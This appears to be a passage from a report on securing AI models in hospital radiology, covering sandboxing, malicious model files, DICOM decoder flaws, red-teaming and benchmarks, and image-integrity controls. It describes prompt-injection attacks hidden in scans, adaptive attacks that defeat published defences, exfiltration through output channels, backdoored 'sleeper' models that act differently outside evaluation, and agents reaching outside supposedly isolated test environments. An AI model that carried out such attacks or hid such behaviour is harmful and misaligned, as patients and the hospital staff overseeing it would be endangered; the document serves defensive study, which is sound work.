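Limits on memory and running time stop one scan from using all of a server's resources. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* (2026) describes nine flaws in Orthanc, an open-source server for medical images. In one of them, a web request gives its size as about 4 gigabytes, and Orthanc reserves that much memory even if no data arrive. A memory limit would protect other programs on the same machine, but it would not keep Orthanc itself running.

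The memory limit has to leave room for large but legitimate examinations. A CT study of 1,000 slices, each 512 × 512 pixels with two bytes per pixel, takes about 524 megabytes. That doubles if the software converts each pixel to a four-byte number, and the model also needs memory. If a scan exceeds a limit, the gateway should report "not analysed", since staff could mistake a missing alert for a negative result.

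The last part is a single output channel that the gateway checks. The bleeding model may return only one number between 0 and 1. The gateway adds the patient's identifiers from its own record of the scan, then builds the result file itself. If it forwarded a file from the sandbox, a compromised model could exploit a flaw in the archive by sending it a malformed image.

Some outputs can hide more stolen data than others. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values. An outline of an organ needs at least one bit per pixel, so a 512 × 512 slice can carry 32 kilobytes, enough for several thousand words of stolen text. An attacker would still need a way to read the outline from the archive.

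Two of the Orthanc flaws leak data in a similar way without a malicious model. A crafted image can make the server copy parts of its memory, possibly including other DICOM data, into the picture it displays. The picture would still have a valid format, so a simple format check would not detect the leak. Starting a fresh process for each patient reduces what could leak, because the new process has not handled anyone else's scan.

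### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own restricted view of files and the network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. If the kernel has a flaw, code in the container may be able to exploit it to take over the host and every other container on it.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The hypervisor usually offers fewer functions to attack than a full kernel, so a virtual machine generally gives stronger isolation, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

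The settings of a container or virtual machine can matter more than the choice between them. Isolation provides almost no protection if a container has administrator rights over the host, or if a virtual machine stores a password that gives full access to the archive. The containers that PACS-AI uses seem reasonable for models from known developers, but a model file of uncertain origin justifies the extra overhead of a virtual machine.

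### Model files that run code

A model file may contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that those instructions can import and run almost any Python function. An attacker's code can therefore run as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model has processed a scan. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control of the computer.

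In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop probably overstates the change, because the earlier study included older repositories and relied on file extensions, while the later one also checked whether doubtful files used pickle. Older models also remain in use.

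The simplest remedy is a format such as SafeTensors, which stores only the model's numerical weights. But developers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in the same repository. Conversion also does not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

Another option is a restricted loader, which refuses any function not on an approved list. PyTorch, a common framework for building models, has one. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a file this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off to keep their models working. PickleBall instead builds the approved list from the source code of the library that produced the model. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious files but failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

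Scanners examine a file without loading it, but their false alarms can be a burden. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

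The collection included an attack that existing scanners could not reliably follow, in which the file first changes a lookup table so that a harmless-looking reference leads to a dangerous function. But the same team built the scanner and the test collection. Even if future attacks resembled those 92 files, a scanner that caught all 92 could still miss about 3% of future attacks. Attackers can also keep changing a file until a scanner accepts it.

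A safer format does not eliminate the risk either. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously undisclosed flaws in loading methods that developers advertised as secure. Each flaw let a model file run code. Some affected the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular framework, whose files describe the model in plain data.

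MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical-imaging AI, has had similar problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Monai package* lists three flaws from 2025. Two could let a malicious file run code, and the third could let an archive overwrite other files while MONAI unpacked it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) reports that one part of MONAI used PyTorch's restricted loader but others, such as the code that loads saved training states, did not.

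A similar inconsistency came to light in January 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that one MONAI download function unpacked archives without checking where the files would go. Comparable functions in the toolkit already had this check, and the developers have since fixed the omission. In both cases, a hospital could have correctly confirmed that MONAI had a safe way to load or unpack files and still been at risk.

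A sandbox limits the damage when the loader or scanner fails. The malicious code still runs, but it cannot read passwords, alter the model or contact its author. This works only if staff also load the file in a sandbox when they first evaluate it. Qin and colleagues used an isolated container to load PyTorch files that had no scan result.

### Flaws in software that reads images

Even a trustworthy model depends on software that opens files from untrusted sources. A DICOM file contains its image dimensions, which the decoder uses to calculate how much memory to reserve. Several of the Orthanc flaws involve this calculation. If the software multiplies width by height in a 32-bit number, a result above about 4.29 billion wraps round to a smaller one. The software then reserves too little memory and writes part of the image over adjacent data. This can crash the server and, in some conditions,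 let the attacker run code. Some malicious files could stay in the archive and trigger the flaw again whenever Orthanc processed them.

The programs people use to view scans have the same weakness. *MicroDicom DICOM Viewer*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a flaw in that viewer that could let an attacker run code if a user takes some action first. RadiAnt's *Security Advisory CVE-2026-17264* describes a crafted compressed image that crashes the company's viewer. RadiAnt considers code execution possible but knows of no demonstration. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* lists three more imaging products between May and July 2025. A sandbox around the AI model does not protect a radiologist who opens a malicious file in one of these programs.

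CISA's *ICSMA-26-083-01* (2026) describes a flaw in GDCM, a software library for reading DICOM files, that lets a single malformed file use up the computer's memory. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but the library's maintainer had not responded to the agency, so a fix may not be available. Until there is one, a memory limit can at least contain the damage.

A flaw in a shared library can also affect products with different names. In December 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV25–838)* (2025) listed GDCM with medInria and a product it called "Simple TK". The grouping suggests that they share a component, so a hospital needs to know which libraries its AI products contain as well as the products' names.

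Developers can reduce the risk by putting the decoder and the model in separate sandboxes. The decoder turns the DICOM file into a plain grid of pixel values, and the model receives only that grid. A malicious image that takes over the decoder then cannot reach the model's process. The separation also means that a malicious model does not receive the patient's name from the header, although it may still receive any text in the image itself.

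### Images that are also programs

A DICOM file begins with 128 bytes that the standard leaves unspecified, so that one file can be valid in two formats. According to *CVE-2019-11687*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, this space can hold the start of an executable program. In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz demonstrated a file that opened as a normal scan in a DICOM viewer but ran as a Windows program when given a different file extension. The security firm Praetorian later extended the idea to Linux.

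Viewing such a scan does not run the program. A person or other malicious software has to start it, and CISA's *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices* classifies the problem as requiring local access. The file could still hide the second stage of an attack. The standards body DICOM (2019) advised hospitals to scan medical images for viruses and to block programs from running when they import discs.

The same rule works in a sandbox, where the operating system can block any file in the scan folder from running. The gateway can also overwrite the first 128 bytes in the copy it gives the model. The original stays intact, which matters if another department relies on the file's second format. If the model receives only pixel values, the embedded program never reaches it.

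### What isolation costs

Most large imaging models need access to a graphics processor (GPU), which weakens the sandbox. A program in a container has to communicate with the GPU's driver, a large piece of software in the host's kernel, and a flaw in the driver could let the program escape the container. A hospital can instead assign the whole GPU to one virtual machine, which then runs the driver itself. Other models cannot use that GPU at the same time unless the hardware supports dividing it, so a department with ten small models might need several more GPUs.

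Delay matters most in urgent work such as stroke imaging. If a model's file is 4 gigabytes and the disk reads 500 megabytes a second, loading it afresh for each scan adds eight seconds, plus the time to start the sandbox. That is small compared with the average 30-second delay from PACS-AI's usual practice of checking for new scans every 60 seconds, but it adds up when several scans are waiting. Keeping one sandbox running removes the loading delay but may leave an earlier patient's data in memory. A hospital could instead keep a clean sandbox ready with the model already loaded and discard it after each scan. This uses extra memory, but seems worthwhile for stroke imaging.

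Containers make updates harder because each usually has its own copies of software libraries. Updating DCMTK on the host does not update the copy inside a vendor's container, so the hospital has to wait for the vendor. Agarwal reported the DCMTK flaws on 11 May 2026 and the developers finished the fixes on 29 May, but no official release included them when CISA published its advisory on 30 June. The ACR advises hospitals to keep an inventory of model versions and asks manufacturers to notify customers before installing new ones. Also listing each model's libraries in the inventory would make affected containers easier to find.

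Vendors often want to log in remotely to investigate faults, which a closed sandbox prevents. The hospital can open a connection for a single support session and close it afterwards, but someone has to be available to do this at night. For remote access generally, CISA recommends more secure methods such as a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the connection, but warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. An attacker could still use an infected vendor laptop to reach the hospital through the VPN. For many faults, the hospital could avoid a login by sending the vendor an error log without patient data.

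### Checking the boundary

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that the operators believed were isolated. A hospital therefore has to run its own tests of the boundary, even if the vendor describes the product as sandboxed.

Staff can test the sandbox by running a harmless program inside it that tries to contact an outside address, look up a domain name, change the model file, open another patient's scan and exceed the memory limit. Every attempt should fail, and a log outside the sandbox should record it. Staff need to repeat the test after updates and support sessions, because someone may have left a connection open. Passing the test shows only that the routes they tried are closed.

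### A wrong result through the permitted channel

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can let through a wrong result from a model with a backdoor. Suppose a head CT shows a large bleed but also contains the backdoor's trigger, so the bleed-detection model returns a score of 0.02. Every check passes because the score is within the allowed range, the gateway attaches it to the right patient, and the program has used little memory and made no network connections. The patient may then wait hours for a radiologist to read the scan.

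Isolation cannot stop a wrong answer from reaching clinicians, because the hospital wants the model's answers to leave the sandbox. A single wrong yes-or-no answer can cause a bleed to be missed.

The sandbox does make the error easier to investigate, because staff who have kept the scan and the model version can rerun the case under nearly identical conditions.

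## Adversarial testing: what it shows and what it misses

A sandbox does not stop a model from returning wrong answers, so a hospital needs another way to find models that give wrong answers under attack. One way is to attack the models before using them in patient care. However, "testing" can refer to several activities, some of which involve no attack.

### Four kinds of test

Hospitals use local acceptance testing to check whether a product works with their own patients, scanners and software. Staff run the product on past scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with targets they set beforehand. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends using cases that match the department's usual mix. Such a test might show that a fracture detector does badly on images from one old X-ray machine. It is designed to find ordinary errors, since nobody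 involved is trying to fool the detector.

Benchmark testing compares a model with others on a fixed set of questions. The set may include attacks, but they are the same for every model and were not designed for the hospital's product.

In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the hospital's computers with its permission. They might start on the guest wireless network to see whether they can reach the image archive. They would report an archive that accepts images from any machine, but would not normally check whether text in a scan can mislead a VLM.

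Red teamers start from a harm and test whether an attacker could cause it by any route. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) traces the practice to military exercises. A team told to keep a tumour out of a signed report could put text in the scan, steal a password, or phone the IT help desk and pretend to be a radiologist. The findings depend heavily on who is on the team and how long they have.

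A vendor's claim that its product has passed security testing could refer to any of these. If the vendor means a penetration test of its servers, the hospital still doesn't know whether the product resists prompt injection.

### Designing a sound test

Suppose a department wants to attack a sandboxed copy of a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The testers have to decide which attacker to simulate. A referring clinic can add text to an image but cannot log in to the hospital's systems, whereas a dishonest technician may be able to do both.

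Testers have to decide how much of the model the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see probability scores from those who see only the answers. The clinic may see neither the scores nor the answers, but if the model is open, the clinic would have white-box access, and the testers should too.

Radiologists need to define clinical harm before the test starts. Omitting a collapsed lung from a draft report is clinically harmful, but obeying an instruction to write in capitals probably is not. Many published attack success rates would count both as successful attacks.

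Testers also need to run the model on the same X-rays without an attack, to see which errors the attack caused. Suppose the model misses 20 of 200 collapsed lungs on the original X-rays and 80 after the testers add hostile text. The miss rate under attack is 40%, but if the 80 include the original 20, the attack changed 60 of the 180 originally correct answers, or 33%. Repeating the test with harmless lettering of the same size would show whether the words matter or whether any lettering confuses the model.

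Tests of a defence should also check that the system still does its job, because a filter that rejects every scan would reduce the attack success rate to zero but be useless. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure how often a system completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

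Lempinen and colleagues point out that one run per case is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a harmful answer in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while the chance that ten runs all miss it is 11%.

The hospital also has to repeat the test after every update to the model or the software around it. A new DICOM decoder might pass on header text that the old one removed, even though the model has not changed. Rerunning stored attacks costs much less than red teaming, so a reasonable compromise would be to rerun them after each update and bring back the red team when the model gains a new tool or starts to read a new source of text.

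### Scoring harm in MPIB

*MPIB*, the medical prompt-injection benchmark mentioned earlier, tests how models respond to deliberate attacks. Developed at Seoul National University, it contains 9,697 text cases built from two public sets of medical questions. Only 1,226 cases contain an attack, with the hostile text in the user's question in 644 of them and in a document supplied to the model, such as a false guideline update, in the other 582. The remaining cases test how models handle ordinary and vaguely worded questions.

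A language model rates the harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of answers that score at least 2, meaning they could mislead someone. Its Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share that score at least 3, meaning they could cause serious harm. With hostile documents, 53.1% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers scored at least 2, but only 7.8% scored at least 3. A hospital that saw only the first figure could greatly overestimate the risk of serious harm.

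The developers split the cases into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets. All versions of one source question stay in the same set, so a defence cannot succeed by memorising questions. But every type of attack, such as an invented citation or an altered dose, appears in all three sets. A good score therefore does not show that a defence trained on these cases can handle a new type of attack.

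The developers compared four defences on 13 models. One adds a system prompt that ranks the developer's instructions above the documents. The other three use a small language model to remove hostile commands from the user's question, the documents, or both. The table gives the serious-harm rate for five of the models when the attack was in a document.

| Model | No defence | Stricter prompt | Question cleaned | Documents cleaned | Both cleaned |
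|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.5% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.6% | 10.9% | 26.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron-70B | 53.1% | 48.4% | 45.3% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 64.1% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 64.1% |

No defence was consistently the best, and some made results worse. Each figure comes from only 64 cases, so Qwen-2.5-72B's improvement was a drop from five harmful answers to one. When the attack was in the question, cleaning the question helped most often, but the lowest serious-harm rate among the 13 models was still 50.7%.

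The developers also found 14 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B was safe on its own but gave a harmful answer after the cleaning step. The step had removed the patient's description and left the hostile text. Cleaning both the question and the documents raised Meditron-70B's rate of wrongly refusing harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%.

The choice of judge affects the results more than the choice of defence. For attacks placed in the question, the main judge rated 71.9% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B as seriously harmful, while two other language models gave that rating to 20.9% and none. Those two judges also ranked the defences in an order almost unrelated to the main judge's. Two physicians agreed about serious harm in 97.3% of 300 answers, but that comparison did not include the automated judge. A department using the benchmark would need its own doctors to score at least a sample of the answers.

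### Two tests with radiology images

For *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) created more than 30,000 altered cases from 5,000 chest X-rays. The text attacks include commands to ignore earlier instructions, requests for patients' identities and pressure to sound certain. The image changes include noise, hidden data and randomly placed arrows. The cases mainly test how models handle deliberate attacks, though noise and stray arrows also occur in ordinary practice.

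Two language models rate each answer from 0 to 4 on eight scales, such as leaking confidential data or affecting medical decisions. The rating for prompt injection rose by an average of 0.74 standard deviations, and the rating for attacks whose effects persist into later questions rose by 0.90. The rating for overload barely changed. These figures show which attacks affected the ratings most, but they don't measure how many X-rays the tested models misread.

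The average rise was 0.75 for Llama-3.2-11B and 0.32 for GPT-4o. However, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the text attacks that worked best on Llama-3.2-11B, which makes the comparison unfair to that model. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for how well the two judges agreed, with correlations above 0.82 on every scale in one place and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another. It reports an average disagreement of up to 6.32 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. The collection of attacks may be more useful to a hospital than the scores. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that developers run it automatically every time they change a model.

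In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle ordinary mistakes in questions, rather than attempts to deceive them. They trained a model called Neuro-VL on nearly a million CT and MRI studies, mostly of the head and brain, from the University of Michigan's health system. They then asked Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4 questions that contained a mistaken assumption, such as a request to describe the abscess on a normal scan. A doctor in a hurry might ask such a question. The team calls this red teaming, but it used a prepared set of questions, so it is closer to a benchmark.

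For the 320 normal studies, a model succeeded if it did not report significant disease. For the 246 MRI studies that showed a brain tumour or a stroke, it had to identify the right kind of disease.

| Study | Wording of the question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal | Assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal | Assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
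| Tumour or stroke | Gives the correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke | Gives the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

A model that always agreed with the question would score 100% when the question gave the correct diagnosis and 0% when it gave the wrong one. GPT-5.4's score of 99.6% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

The team also put misleading clinical context (symptoms, a supposed finding on an earlier scan or a suspected diagnosis) before a neutral question. On normal studies, GPT-5.4 avoided reporting nonexistent disease 73.4% to 89.1% of the time, depending on the type of context, and Neuro-VL did so 94.4% to 99.7% of the time. In one failure, GPT-5.4, given context that mentioned a fever, described an apparent pocket of pus on a normal MRI. When the context pointed to the wrong disease on an abnormal scan, success rates ranged from 70.3% to 86.2% for GPT-5.4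 and from 86.6% to 95.9% for Neuro-VL.

Neuro-VL had an advantage because its developers had trained it on examples that correct false assumptions and then designed the test themselves. The result suggests that developers can train a model to rely on the image rather than on a false assumption in the question. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, since an attacker could keep rewording the question until the model gave a wrong answer.

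### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. If attackers learn that a filter looks for commands, they can rewrite a command as a clinical opinion. If they learn that the hospital compresses every image, they can look for pixel changes that survive compression. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except its passwords and keys.

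Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, using automated search to adapt their attacks to each one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that only change the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with a standard list of attacks and over 95% with adapted ones.

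The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. An attacker at a referring clinic, with one attempt and no feedback, would probably succeed much less often. The 90% success rate is a good reason to distrust a near-zero rate from a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't predict how often attacks on a hospital would succeed.

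He and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested seven defences on a small open model. The success rate of the most effective attack on each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adapted ones. Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adapted ones on only 40, which the team had selected as vulnerable. Their own defence trains a model to check that each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of the six adapted attacks below 10%, but these results don't include attempts by anyone outside the team to break it.

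### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to hide a tumour from a model and every one fails. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, because 300 failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance if the true rate were any higher. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. A single success in the 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

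The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team tried 30 similar wordings on each of 10 scans, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the scan, the 300 attempts would provide little more information than 10. The upper bound for 10 attempts is 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those the team tried. If all 300 used visible lettering, it does not cover faint lettering or a false referral letter, and an attacker could use either.

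*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures as it tried to extract secrets from nine protected systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One that used ordinary software to check the model's output before the user saw it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker built new attempts on earlier ones, these attacks do not support the 0.02% upper bound on the leak rate that independent attacks would give. The result also does not transfer easily to radiology reports, because software can search an answer for a known password but has no comparable way to recognise a false "no abnormality".

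### Why a backdoored model passes

A backdoor is an extreme case of an untested attack. Ordinary test cases rarely contain its trigger, so adding more of them barely improves the hospital's chance of finding the backdoor.

Suppose the trigger is a small mark that appears by accident in one X-ray out of 100,000. A hospital that runs an acceptance test on 5,000 X-rays has about a 5% chance of including even one with the mark. If the test did include one, and the model is normally 95% accurate, staff would have to notice the one error caused by the trigger among about 250 ordinary errors.

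*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* argues that difficult, multistep cases are more likely than exam questions to expose a poisoned model's faulty reasoning. That may be true if the poisoning has spread false medical information through the model. But difficult cases would not expose a backdoor if they, like the exam questions, lacked its trigger. The article also recommends tests specifically for backdoors. It advises hospitals to investigate a model that fails late in the process instead of just rejecting it, since the failure may indicate a sophisticated attack.

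In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a language model can behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour when it detects a certain context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger for this hidden behaviour, or backdoor, can be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions. The backdoors survived three common kinds of safety training, based on examples of good answers, human preferences and deliberately difficult prompts. One likely reason is that training mainly corrects behaviour that occurs while it is under way, and the harmful behaviour did not appear without its trigger. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show that commercial models contain them.

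Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output. It identified 36 of 41 language models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the calculation above. When the harmful output was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

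Other researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal values to recognise when it was about to switch behaviour. In controlled tests, these detectors ranked a harmful case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector could help a hospital that never discovers the trigger, but it has to run alongside the model and read its internal values. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may not allow that.

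*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method of searching for prompts close to a backdoor's trigger. One test model had a backdoor triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator would have a strong clue but would still need to find the exact trigger.

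Specialised training has also removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, so the 2024 result does not mean that backdoors are impossible to remove. None of these methods can certify that a model is free of backdoors. The tests used language models with triggers in text, so they are weak evidence about image triggers, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray.

### Whether testing is a layer

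Adversarial testing blocks nothing while the system runs, which is a good argument for removing it from the list of layers from the Vienna congress. A hospital that counts testing as a fourth layer may think an attacker has to get past four safeguards when there are only three. A good test result could even make patients less safe if managers took it as a reason to drop the approval rule.

Without testing, nobody knows how well the other three layers work. The two prompt-based defences that failed over 95% of the time against informed attackers had looked almost perfect against a fixed list of attacks. Adding safeguards can also backfire. In the *MPIB* results for attacks placed in the question, Llama-3.1-8B gave seriously harmful answers in 76.1% of cases without a defence and 80.6% when both the question and the documents were cleaned. The difference is only three cases out of 67, so it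 may be chance, but the results offer little evidence that cleaning protected the model.

Testing safeguards separately does not show how many attacks they stop together. Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 attacks, and the staff who approve the results, tested on the same 100, also stop 90. Together they might stop all 100, or only 90 if both miss the same 10. The hospital can find out by recording which attacks each one missed.

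A hospital should not count testing as one of the safeguards between an attacker and a patient, but it should also hesitate to count any safeguard that nobody has tried to break. Before a red team starts work, the hospital needs to set aside money and staff time for repairs. It also needs to keep monitoring the system while it is in use.

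## System-level controls: networks, identity, image integrity and governance

If a red team gets a forged scan into the archive, the hospital has to change who can write to the archive, how images reach it, and how staff detect altered files. Retraining the model will not fix the fault. Most of these system-level controls would be worth having even in a department without AI.

### Who can connect

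User authentication guards against an attacker logging in as someone else. Multifactor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from the radiologist's phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. It does not stop a radiologist from misusing their own account, or an attacker from taking over a computer after its user has logged in.

Machines in radiology also need to prove their identity, but often don't. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched the internet in October 2025 for services that use the main medical data protocols, and found 1,780 DICOM services that gave unknown callers access to patient records. Many others refused the connection because the caller did not supply the server's title. But a title has at most 16 characters and often appears in the software's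 manual, and 170 servers disclosed theirs through a directory service on the same machine. A stronger method is to give each machine a certificate, a digital identity document that only the holder of a matching secret key can use.

The team also found 917 services that used HL7. None appeared to use HL7's own user authentication, and only 14 appeared to check who had sent a message. Because HL7 mainly adds or changes records, Brüggemann and colleagues assume that outsiders could alter data on almost all of these services. They did not try to alter any data and only searched for a fictional patient. If they are right, an outsider could add a false clinical history to a health record without touching the image archive, and a language model could later read that history.

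### Separating networks and limiting requests

Network separation blocks an attacker who has compromised one computer from reaching the rest of the hospital's network. A radiology network might allow scanners to send images to the archive and the archive to exchange files with the AI server, and block all other connections. An office computer infected by a phishing email could not then reach the archive. Separation does not stop an attack that uses a permitted connection, such as a doctored scan from a referring clinic.

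A mistake in this separation is usually what exposes an archive, and strangers find exposed archives quickly. For nine months, Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server that imitated a medical system. It received 3,425 DICOM requests, typically between 4 and 22 a day. Most only tested the connection, but about 12% searched for patient records.

Warning the owners of exposed systems made little difference. Four weeks after the team sent warnings about 5,806 machines to 550 email addresses, the number of exposed DICOM machines had fallen by only 1.6%. Yaben and colleagues also saw little improvement after notifying owners in 2026. A hospital shouldn't wait for a warning, and can search its own internet addresses for exposed systems with the tools Brüggemann and colleagues published.

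Request limits make it harder to overload a system or query it in bulk. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 answers to copy a model. At 60 requests an hour from one account, this would take about a week, which gives staff time to notice. With 20 stolen accounts it would take just over eight hours, so the hospital also needs a limit on total use. But an emergency department may legitimately send many CT scans at once after a major accident. Reserving some capacity for urgent scans is safer than rejecting everything above the limit.

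### The altered CT scans of 2019

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the best-known demonstration of image forgery in radiology, shows why these controls matter. The researchers trained an image generator to add or remove lung nodules in CT scans. The software cut out a small cube of the scan, replaced its centre with tissue that matched the surroundings, and pasted the cube back.

Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that researchers had altered most of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, of which only five had an added tumour and only five had a removed one. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals according to the paper's summary, or 70% and 90% according to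 its results section.

A cancer-screening AI that won a 2017 competition found cancer in all 30 scans to which tumours had been added and missed it in 26 of the 30 from which tumours had been removed. A simpler forgery, pasting in another patient's tumour, did not work. One of the radiologists recognised all ten examples because the pasted tumours did not fit the surrounding anatomy.

With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. They entered the CT room at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The workstation sent the scan once without encryption and once over TLS, the usual way to encrypt network connections, but the images were readable both times. Within ten minutes the device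 had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

A locked door or properly configured encryption could have stopped this intrusion. The TLS connection was readable, which suggests that a hospital should inspect its network traffic rather than rely on a setting indicating that encryption is on. The demonstration involved one hospital and three radiologists, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work today.

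### What can reveal an altered image

An attacker can alter an image on its way to the archive, while it is stored there, or after it leaves for a radiologist's screen or another hospital. Some safeguards protect the image at only some of these stages.

Encryption in transit protects a connection between two machines. With TLS, the machines agree on secret keys, and each block of data carries a check value. If someone changes a block, the check fails and the receiver rejects it. This protection ends when the receiver decrypts the image. Encrypting stored files protects patients' privacy if someone steals a disk, but a user with permission to open and save a file can still alter it.

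A digital signature stays with the image and lets recipients check whether it has been altered. The scanner's software calculates a hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if even one pixel changed, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot create a valid one for an altered image. *Deepfake Media Forensics* describes such signatures as "almost perfect" compared with software that looks for signs of forgery, which wrongly flags some genuine images and misses some forged ones.

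Signatures fail if an attacker steals the secret key or alters the image before the scanner signs it. An attacker can also delete the signature, which may not make staff suspicious if older scanners never sign their images. Legitimate changes can cause false alarms. For example, correcting a misspelled name invalidates a signature that covers the whole file. DICOM avoids this by allowing a signature to cover only selected parts, such as the pixels.

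A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image's pixels, so it remains when software removes the DICOM header. A fragile watermark breaks when someone edits the image and can show where the edit was, while a robust one survives copying and compression and can label an image as computer-generated. But watermarks alter the image slightly, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no medical products that used watermarking. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* adds that attackers may be able to change a watermark. Labelling generated images also doesn't catch forgeries made with software that adds no label.

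A chain-of-custody record lists each transfer and change, with the time and the person or program responsible. If it also includes a hash at each step, staff can tell when an unexplained change occurred. For example, if the hash was the same at the scanner and when the image reached the archive but different a month later, somebody altered the image in storage. An attacker with administrator access might also rewrite the record, so the hospital should keep it on a separate system.

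The table shows when each safeguard can reveal a change, assuming that somebody checks.

| Safeguard | Change before storage | Change during storage | Change after storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Only on the encrypted connection | No | Only on the encrypted connection |
| Signature added by the scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature added by the archive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fragile watermark added by the scanner | Usually | Usually | Usually |
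| Custody record with hashes from the scanner onwards | Yes | Yes | Only in systems that keep the record |

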